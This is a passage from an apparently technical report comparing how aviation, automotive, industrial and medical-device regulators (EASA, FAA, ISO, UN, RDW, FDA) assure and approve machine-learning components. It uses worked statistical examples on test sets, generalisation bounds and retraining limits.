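EASA expanded the process into numbered objectives in a series of concept papers. The papers are guidance, which the agency applies to individual projects through special conditions while it prepares rules. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight (Level 2). For many objectives, EASA suggests how a developer might comply.

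Pai's system for warning taxiing pilots of "No Entry" signs can illustrate the steps. The design choices added to it here are hypothetical.

### Requirements that appear during development

Developers first collect the safety, functional and other requirements that apply to the learned component (objective DA-02). They then list the parameters of its operational design domain, such as brightness and camera blur, and give each a range (DA-03).

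EASA allows this domain to be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft operates, so that the component is used only where it performs well enough. A team whose network can't read snow-covered signs could therefore exclude snow, even after the first training runs. The team has to document this late decision, and the requirements must include a way to monitor whether the component is still inside its domain. Experts review whether the domain's parameters and ranges are correct and complete (DA-07).

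Under Objective DA-04, developers must set data quality requirements for how annotators label the images, where the data come from, how complete and representative they are, and how independent the test set is from the training set.

Many of these will be derived requirements, which developers must validate and pass to the people who assess the system's safety (DA-08 and DA-09). EASA names seven objectives that can produce derived requirements, including those on the operational domain, data quality, model architecture, training settings and conversion to the aircraft's hardware.

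If the annotators decide to skip any sign that is mostly covered by snow, that rule belongs under DA-04. The safety assessors should therefore see it and ask what happens when an aircraft encounters such a sign. Somebody still has to recognise the rule as a requirement, but EASA's list makes that more likely by showing developers where to look.

### Collecting and checking data

The developer must collect data that match the operational domain (DM-01) and check that the labels meet the quality requirements (DM-02). EASA expects the developer to create, refine and review the labelling rules. If an outside company does the labelling, the developer must set the required label quality.

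Developers also have to define and document how they clean and transform the data (DM-03 to DM-05). EASA lists the removal of supposed outliers as a possible source of error. For example, a photograph of a sign half buried in snow could be mistaken for an outlier. EASA also suggests flipping images to fill gaps in a dataset, which is harmless for a symmetrical sign but not for the road-sign arrows in the earlier example.

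The developers then divide the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). For safety-related applications, no item in the test set should also appear in the other two. EASA may accept some overlap for less critical functions, but this can make the measured error too low. If a fifth of the test images come from the training set and the network has memorised them, a true error of 5% will be measured as 4%.

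Completeness is harder to verify (DM-07). One method divides the operational domain into cells, one for each combination of conditions, and counts the images in each. In the earlier example with nearly 10 million combinations, a million images would leave about 90% of the cells empty even if every image fell in a different cell.

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find practical ways of meeting the learning assurance objectives. According to EASA, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the two-year study. The concept paper concludes from the project's work on data completeness that developers must assess each dataset individually, using several methods, and that this usually takes extensive expert work and judgment.

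MLEAP identified useful tools. One projects a dataset onto two or three dimensions so that an expert can look for clusters and empty regions, but the projection can hide gaps in other dimensions. Another measures how similar the training and test sets are, but it won't reveal that both lack a condition such as snow. Someone still has to decide which conditions matter and how large a gap is acceptable.

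EASA advises developers to set requirements for the method of checking whether the data are representative before they choose one, so that they don't justify a convenient result afterwards. It also wants each dataset to be traceable to its source, with every operation along the way reproducible. A reviewer can then test the records by rerunning the documented steps on the original images. If this produces a different dataset, the records are missing a step.

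### Training settings and model selection

Developers must describe the model's architecture (LM-01) and set requirements for its training (LM-02). LM-02 covers many choices that are usually recorded only in a configuration file: the learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance measures, the starting weights, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. EASA wants the planning documents to explain how the team will select and validate these requirements. Teams often find good settings by trial and error, so an accurate plan may describe a search procedure rather than final values.

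After training, the team records how the error fell and how the model scored on the validation set (LM-05). It must also show that the training process is reproducible (LM-07) and analyse its stability (LM-11). For the stability analysis, EASA mentions replacing data points, adding labelling errors and changing the random starting weights.

Of the objectives, LM-11 is closest to the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues and is probably the most likely to expose underspecification. But it doesn't specify how many times to repeat the training, how much variation is acceptable, or whether to compare the copies in unfamiliar conditions as well as on ordinary test images.

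None of the learning objectives explicitly requires the team to report how many models it trained and rejected. The suggested configuration records cover the datasets behind the frozen model (CM-01), so a team could probably comply without keeping records of the rejected models. This omission is significant because a reviewer needs to know how many models the team tried in order to judge a test score.

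The team then tests the selected model and sends the result to the safety assessors (LM-09). If the test reveals a weakness, the team may have to improve the data or settings and train the model again. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new one. The team also tests the model under small disturbances, such as sensor noise (LM-12), and under adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the operational domain and inputs designed to fool the network (LM-13).

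EASA suggests that performance tests cover every pair of operational parameters (LM-16). Ten conditions with five values each give 1,125 pairs of values, which are far more practical to test than the roughly 10 million full combinations. However, these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as snow, low sun and a dirty lens.

### Quantified generalisation bounds

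Objective LM-04 requires developers to provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, and LM-14 requires them to verify these on the test set. Such a bound limits the gap *G* between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in use. It holds with a stated probability of at least 1 − *δ*. EASA gives this classic example:

*G* < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension of the model family, a measure of its complexity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples for which, however yes-or-no labels are assigned, some model in the family can reproduce them.

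If *d* and *n* are both 1 million and *δ* is 0.05, the bound is 0.83. A network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong up to 83% of the time in use. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

Developers can instead derive a bound from test results. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, but it requires a large test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, developers need about 15,000 independent test cases to be 95% confident that one frozen model's error in use is at most one percentage point above its test error. If they test 20 models and keep the best, they need about 30,000.

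Both kinds of bound assume that the data in use come from the same distribution as the development data. A clinic therefore could not have learned from them that its new retinal camera might make some copies of a network less reliable than others.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

The second V covers changes made after training. Developers must document any compression that may affect the model's behaviour and assess its effect (LM-06). They set tolerances for differences between the trained and converted models (IMP-01), check that the conversion preserved the required properties (IMP-06), and repeat the performance test on the converted model (IMP-08).

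This part of learning assurance is closest to conventional verification, because the trained model's output is the expected answer for every input. An engineer can run both versions on the same unlabeled images and count the differences in their outputs.

EASA also wants a final check that the earlier checks were complete. The developers reassess the operational domain and confirm that the datasets suited it (DM-08).

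The requirements are looser for ready-made models. If a developer buys a trained network, LM-02 does not apply, and EASA lets sufficiently detailed documentation from the seller satisfy several other learning objectives. A harmful training choice by the seller could therefore go unrecorded in the application. The buyer must still prepare a test set, and would depend on it to reveal such a choice.

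### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says that it applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which doesn't. Rules for generative AI and other techniques are to follow. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), EASA also wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

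This first proposal is a general framework. EASA promised a second one in 2026 that would apply it to individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by 10 September 2026 the public comment period on the first proposal had closed and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA had also not yet issued the second proposal.

In June 2026 EASA proposed extending its guidance to harder cases in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, whose human users may be remote or absent.

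In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a score called a reward. There may be no labelled images to audit, so the design of the reward and the simulator would probably need the scrutiny that labels and datasets get in Issue 02. A mistake in the reward could be as harmful and as easy to overlook as a bad labelling rule.

### The draft industry standard

Aviation regulators usually rely on industry standards for the details of compliance. EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C for software. Since 2019, a joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International has worked on a counterpart for machine learning. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

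The standard's basic unit is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single unit for assurance. In the sign detector, it would include the network and the code that crops and rescales each image. Including this code matters because a crop that cuts off signs at the edge of the picture can be as harmful as a badly trained network.

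The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stay frozen in use and that the safety analysis assigns to assurance level C or lower. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA also intends to reject learned components at those levels initially, and it won't lower a component's assurance level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system.

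SAE International and EUROCAE present the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Another reason for the limit is that testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. Aviation authorities generally allow major failures, which level C covers, no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A developer could confirm that rate, which is the same as the incubator's maximum failure rate, by testing, but could not confirm the rate required for catastrophic failures.

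The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. In June 2026 the standard was still under development, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

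Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried about such a delay because it wanted the standard to support its own rules. Until both are finished, developers in Europe have to work mainly from the concept papers and their project-by-project agreements with EASA.

### The American approach

The FAA wants to learn from applications before writing general rules, whereas EASA wrote general guidance before approving its first applications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with functions whose failure would do little harm and using existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA would approve learned systems first.

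When a design raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, a document that sets out how the applicant can show that the product complies. The FAA has used one for a Collins function that recommends cruising altitudes. This approach ties the requirements to real products, but other developers can't easily predict what the FAA will require. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest publishing more detailed issue papers for common uses.

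They also report a more basic FAA concern, that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column applies the six characteristics to the sign detector.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
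| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Share of labelled signs that the network finds |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Response to a sign at dusk, and to heavy snow if the domain excludes it |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | Estimated share of new signs missed |
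| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | A 95% upper limit on that share |
| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes | Effect of a smudge on the lens |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Images from every range of distance, light and weather |

### Would either approach catch a harmful undocumented choice?

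The case for focusing on the deployed model is strong. A reviewer who read only the development records of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 would have seen nearly identical files and could not have told which copies did badly on pixelated images. A team can also follow every step of a process and still produce a poor model.

EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. This matters most for design choices that affect the test as well as the model.

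Suppose that 2% of "No Entry" signs are mostly covered by snow, that the annotators skipped them in both the training and test images, and that the network misses every one. The test would not reveal these misses. Pai's safety limit works out to two missed signs in 10,000, so these misses alone would exceed it a hundredfold. Examining 12 successive images wouldn't help, because the network would miss the sign in all of them.

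The FAA's list, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, might not catch this mistake either. It measures precision against the expected outputs in the modelling data, and the annotators' rule has already removed the snow-covered signs from those outputs. The completeness requirement would help if the team counted images by snow cover, but not if it counted only "winter" images and had plenty from clear days.

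The table compares how the two kinds of evidence would deal with five choices that a team might fail to document.

| Undocumented choice | Review of the process | Tests of the deployed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators skip signs mostly covered by snow | Can catch it if reviewers have some images labelled again | Catch it only if testers label their own images |
| Developers delete odd-looking images before dividing the data | Can catch it if reviewers rebuild the dataset from its source | Catch it only with separately collected data |
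| Team tests 200 models and reports the best score | Catches it only if logs show every test | Can't reveal it, but a fresh test set gives an unbiased score |
| Unlucky random seed produces a network that relies on the background | Unlikely to catch it | Catch it if a test changes the background |
| Compression weakens detection of distant signs | Can catch it by comparing the two models | Catch it if the test includes enough distant signs |

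An undocumented choice doesn't appear in the records, so a process reviewer has to look for its effects. To find the annotators' unwritten rule, the reviewer could have new annotators label 500 of the original signs from the written instructions. About ten of those signs would be mostly covered by snow, and if the new annotators kept labelling ones that the first group had skipped, the rule would become obvious.

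In practice, the dispute is partly about emphasis. At least nine of EASA's objectives call for tests of the trained or converted model, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe their own draft as performance-based. The FAA did receive a description of the training data and process for the Collins function. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give a good process when the tests are weak, or good tests when the process is poorly documented.

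For functions at levels C and D, tests of the deployed model on independently collected and labelled data deserve more weight because they can reveal a harmful choice even if no one remembers making it. A certifier would still need a few process records to interpret the results, especially the labelling rules and the number of models the team tried on the test set.

That reasoning fails at levels A and B, where nobody can run enough tests. The argument there would have to rely more on process evidence, but no one has shown that a well-documented learning process makes failures as rare as those levels require. It is therefore reasonable, for now, to exclude learned components from levels A and B.

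## Road-vehicle and industrial standards

Carmakers were already selling cars that use neural networks to detect pedestrians when EASA published its first guidance on learned components, so road-vehicle standards have had to catch up with products in use. Three standards now apply together. ISO 26262 covers faults in a specified design, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data and training used to build a learned component.

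### Faults in a specified design

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and set a safety goal for each. They grade each goal from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and the requirements derived from the goal inherit its grade. The grade determines which methods the standard recommends. At grade C, for example, the standard highly recommends software that keeps working in a reduced form after an error. At grade D, it also highly recommends a second, independent channel running in parallel.

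The 2011 edition lists 75 software methods, of which 34 cover individual units of software. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of those 34 do not apply to learned components. One is a rule against reusing variable names, which is irrelevant to a network's weights. Other methods need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read code together. Methods that do not depend on how a component works inside, such as testing values at the edge of the allowed range, apply unchanged. So does fault injection, because a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random. However, most of the highly recommended methods that still apply are for the lower grades, where the risk is smallest.

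The 40% probably overstates the loss, because a naming rule counts as much as a serious test. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state each method's purpose and accept any mature method that serves it. The naming rule, for instance, exists to help readers notice mistakes. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't supply a method for noticing mistakes in millions of weights.

The more serious gap is that ISO 26262 defines a hazard only in terms of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A driver who trusts a steering assistant too much and stops watching the road is in danger even if the assistant works as designed. A pedestrian in lighting that the training images never covered is also in danger, even though the network is running as its developers built it.

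### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes gaps in the specification itself, limits on what a sensor or algorithm can do, and foreseeable misuse. Developers are therefore expected to manage an incomplete specification, whereas ISO 26262 assumes the specification is complete.

Developers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

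Deciding when to stop searching for new scenarios is hard because the number still unseen is unknown. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, roughly estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. Suppose a test fleet drives a million kilometres and records 200 hazardous situations, 30 of which are the only one of their type. The chance that the next hazardous situation will be of a new type is then about 30/200, or 15%. At that rate, the fleet would meet a new type about once every 33,000 km.

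The estimate depends on how analysts sort the situations. If they treat "child behind a van" and "child behind a bus" as one type, fewer types will have occurred only once. Merging types until ten single-occurrence types remain would cut the estimate from 15% to 5% without making the car any safer. The method also assumes that the test routes resemble ordinary driving and that the fleet detects every hazard. The records may not show that a detector missed someone standing safely on the pavement.

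### The pedestrian detector in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it fits with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the surrounding electronics. A pedestrian detector needs all three documents, but the paper's own example, a network that estimates how much charge a battery holds, can do without ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors.

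Developers repeat the cycle of requirements, data, training and testing. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended sources for an AI system's safety requirements, including safety requirements passed down from the vehicle, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses of the AI system, and weaknesses discovered in operation. Developers cannot write requirements from the last source at the start, so including it makes late-emerging decisions an official part of the process.

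The imaginary pedestrian detector illustrates one pass through the process. (Researchers have published a real example for SMIRK, an open-source braking system.) The team has set its requirement, collected data and trained a detector that meets the 99% target, but only because the labelling rule excludes pedestrians who are more than 80% hidden.

A safety analyst then asks about the 300 people the rule excludes, 240 of whom the detector misses. Most of these misses may be harmless, because a person hidden 30 metres ahead becomes visible when they step out. But a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a dry road, including nearly two metres for the five-frame rule. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it has already reacted to the foot or shoulder showing behind the parked van.

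The team could apply the 99% requirement to everyone. That allows 100 misses among the 10,000 people in the test set, and the detector already misses 50 who are in plain view. It now finds 60 of the 300 mostly hidden people and would have to find 250. If trial training suggests that the detector can't achieve this, the team could write a second requirement, such as finding 70% of the mostly hidden people within 14 metres. It would then need new images, a new labelling rule and another round of training. The retrained detector might mistake a bag beside a parked car for a half-hidden child, so the team would have to check the limit on needless braking again and repeat both tests on fresh data.

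The 70% target in this example came from what the network could achieve, and it leaves 30% of those people undetected. Accepting that target may be the right decision, especially if the alternative is a car with no detector, but a team could use the same cycle to lower its targets until the model passes. A certifier should therefore ask whether any target changed after a test and whether the people responsible for the vehicle's safety agreed to the change.

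According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in cars, partly because the model's provider makes many of the important choices before the carmaker's safety engineers become involved.

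### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for factories and covers electronic safety systems in general. ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a way to decide how far such standards can apply to AI, and notes that some safety standards forbid AI outright. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The document sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer set by hand. For Class II, existing standards are insufficient, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary safety properties. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural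 network can be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

A second scale describes how the AI is used. The table's hypothetical examples concern a factory robot that works near people.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A camera network stops the robot when someone comes close |
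| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A network tells a technician that a safety sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stopping logic |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the sensor diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network plans routes that keep the robot away from people |
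| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A network inspects finished parts for scratches |

Class II technology needs extra requirements at levels A1 to C. Class III technology has no accepted route at those levels, so the scheme allows for it only at level D. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in use.

The boundary between Classes II and III therefore matters most, and it depends on judgment. One assessor might accept a set of tests and data checks as enough for the robot's camera network, while another might say that no known method is enough. The manufacturer could use the network to stop the robot in the first case but not in the second.

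ISO/IEC TR 5469 is unusually explicit that AI development may begin with vague specifications or goals. This can undermine even the definition of tolerable safety, because the definition of a safety function depends on the specification. The report expects developers to identify and confirm their acceptance criteria during development. That is realistic, but meeting a criterion is much weaker evidence if the team chose it after seeing the final test results.

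The document is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the guidance as covering both AI used inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The successor is still unfinished. Work on the requirements began in May 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* (2024), and ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* (2026) lists the examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

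### United Nations rules for automated driving

Standards set out how developers should work, but in much of the world a car also needs official approval. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. CTV News reports that the forum added identical rules to two treaties. Members of the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved by other members. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition of approvals.

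The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Objections from 13 of the 62 members would block it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote in which more than half took part.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes four main kinds of evidence. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, from development until after the vehicle is on the road. It must present a safety case, the kind of structured argument the American standard UL 4600 also calls for. It must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and in traffic, and the authority can demand further tests. After approval, it must monitor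 the vehicles and report safety-relevant events.

The performance requirements are mostly qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must turn such phrases into numbers, which the authority then judges as part of the safety case. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records.

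Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that "other road users" should include animals, and some delegates asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The delegates postponed the decision. The pedestrian-detection team faced a similar problem with the child on a scooter, but a regulator's answer would bind every manufacturer.

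Neither Sidley's account nor the list of provisions in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions a separate requirement for training data or labels. Because the safety management system covers development, an auditor could still ask how a company controls its labelling rules, but would have to raise the question on their own initiative.

Authorities that rely on a fixed list of test scenarios would have the same problem as testers who reuse a test set. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) warns that manufacturers can fit their systems to known scenarios and recommends updating and randomising the scenarios. Monitoring vehicles in use is a further safeguard, particularly for retrained models. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says this monitoring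 should give an early warning if a vehicle stops responding as the approved system would, including after a software update.

The forum is already planning changes. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such failures are a particular risk with learned components because thousands of cars may run the same weights and share the same flaw. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

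### Approval before sale and self-certification

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them afterwards. Federal law requires the safety standards to be specific and objective, a requirement that is easier to meet with a braking-distance limit than with a safety case. As of March 2026, no federal regulation covered automated driving systems, although states had their own rules. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace much of the state-by-state system.

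The European system lets an authority question a labelling rule or a change of target before anyone buys the car, when the developers probably still remember their reasons. American regulators normally become involved later, for example after crashes that may lead to a recall. By then there is far more driving data, but collecting it has exposed the public to risk. Approval before sale is the better safeguard against a harmful design choice if the authority examines the development records as well as the car. If the authority tests only the car, the main advantage over the American system is that the check happens earlier.

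### Driving systems trained end to end

A system trained end to end is the hardest case for any of these standards. Salay and colleagues discuss a network that Bojarski and others built in 2016, which turned raw sensor data directly into steering commands without a separate lane detector or path planner. In such a car, no component can be tested against a requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians, because none reports pedestrians.

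Researchers may find parts of the trained network that recognise people, but this structure emerges during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components.

Testing also becomes harder when a single network replaces a separate detector and planner. Suppose the detector has to handle 1,000 kinds of pedestrian image and the planner 100 traffic situations. If the planner sees only the detector's output, a team can test the two separately with 1,100 cases. A single network could behave differently in each of the 100,000 combinations. If the car fails to stop, engineers may not be able to tell whether the network overlooked the person or misjudged the distance.

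Developers have nevertheless moved towards this design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the public evidence for its safety still consists mostly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed. According to the paper, practical systems will probably need separate mechanisms that monitor or limit the network.

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved such a system, a European version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software called FSD Supervised. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of the software (2024) described a single end-to-end network that had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. This was a much easier case than a driverless car because the driver must keep watching the road and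 remains responsible.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted over 18 months. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads, totalling more than 3,000 hours. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared Teslas with and without it. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistics. After the approval, RDW required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones.

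All of this evidence concerns the finished car and its driver. RDW's explanation does not mention training data, labels or how Tesla chose its model. RDW may have examined these and left them out, since it says it cannot publish commercially sensitive information.

The evidence is good for common problems but weak for rare ones. Even if the cars had driven the 1.8 million km without a serious crash, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in 600,000 km. Fatal crashes are hundreds of times rarer than that. The comparison between Teslas may also make the system look better than it is, because people driving test vehicles are probably more alert than ordinary owners.

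RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". By the same calculation, relevant incidents happen less than once in 8 million kilometres, although RDW does not say which incidents count as relevant. The figure covers the network and an attentive driver together, so it doesn't measure how often the network would have crashed alone.

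EU-wide approval requires a majority vote of the member states. In June 2026, the Finnish agency Traficom (2026) was assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. RDW has since approved changes to the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

Each retrained version of an end-to-end network needs new evidence. A fleet of 40,000 cars can match the original 1.8 million kilometres in a few days, at 45 km per car. Monitoring can therefore reveal a common new fault quickly, but only after thousands of owners have driven with it. Releasing each update to a few hundred cars first would expose fewer people.

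## Medical-device rules and the EU AI Act: recorded choices and changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices, like carmakers, need new evidence each time they retrain a model. In the United States, a maker can agree with the FDA beforehand on the changes it will make and the tests each new version must pass. The agreement sets the tests before anyone has seen the results, without specifying the new model's weights. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, also allows for planned changes but relies more on requiring developers to record their choices and the reasons for them.

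### From frozen models to approved plans

American makers generally need a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2019 typically used frozen models, and a company had to apply again to retrain one significantly. In April 2019 the agency proposed an alternative in a discussion paper, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a firm legal basis in December 2022. A change that follows an approved plan now needs no new application.

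The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these three parts. The guidance is advisory, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA approves it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could have it seized.

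### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the company expects to make the change, whether a person or the software will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test, and the device must keep its intended use. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another model of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already serves.

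The modification protocol describes how the company will make and check each change, under four headings:

- **Data management:** how the company will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from developers. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also fixes the reference standard, which is the procedure for deciding the right answer in each case.
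- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the measures, the numerical limits and the statistical tests.
- **Updates:** how the company will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

A table then links each planned change to the methods that support it. This is a form of traceability, although it only connects planned changes to tests and doesn't trace anything to the model's weights.

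In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. For example, a patient monitor may work well with either a noisier sensor or a higher alarm threshold, but the two together could make it miss patients who need help.

If a new version fails its tests, the company must record the failure and must not release that version. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. These records could give a reviewer at least a partial count of failed attempts. But the company keeps them in its own files, and when it next applies, the FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan.

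### A retraining example with numerical limits

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when vital signs show that a patient is becoming unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The FDA uses letters as placeholders for the limits, so the numbers here are illustrative.

The original monitor detects 900 of 1,000 episodes of instability (90%) and gives a false alarm in 400 of 4,000 stable periods (10%). Under the plan, a retrained version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity (the share of episodes detected) must lie entirely above −5 percentage points.

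The retrained monitor detects 885 of the same episodes and gives 280 false alarms. The fall in false alarms from 10% to 7% is too large to be chance. For sensitivity, let *b* be the number of episodes that only the original detected and *c* the number that only the new version detected. With *n* episodes, the standard error of the change is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*

If *b* is 40 and *c* is 25, the change is −1.5 points with a standard error of 0.8 points, and the confidence interval runs from −3.1 to +0.1. The new version passes, so the maker can release it without a new application even though it probably misses slightly more emergencies than the original. Developers often make this kind of trade-off at each release, but here the FDA accepted it in advance by approving the 5-point margin.

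The version used for comparison matters as much as the margin. Suppose each retraining lowers the monitor's performance by another 1.5 points and the uncertainty stays the same. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, every version would pass, and after ten updates the monitor would have lost 15 points. If the maker compared each version with the original, the second update would still pass (its interval reaches −4.6), but the third would fail (−6.1). The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

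Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to existing ones. If the existing device has a plan for changes approved in advance, the new device's maker must show equivalence to the version the FDA originally reviewed. The maker can use a version changed under the plan only if the FDA has since cleared that version.

### A real update: Fibresolve

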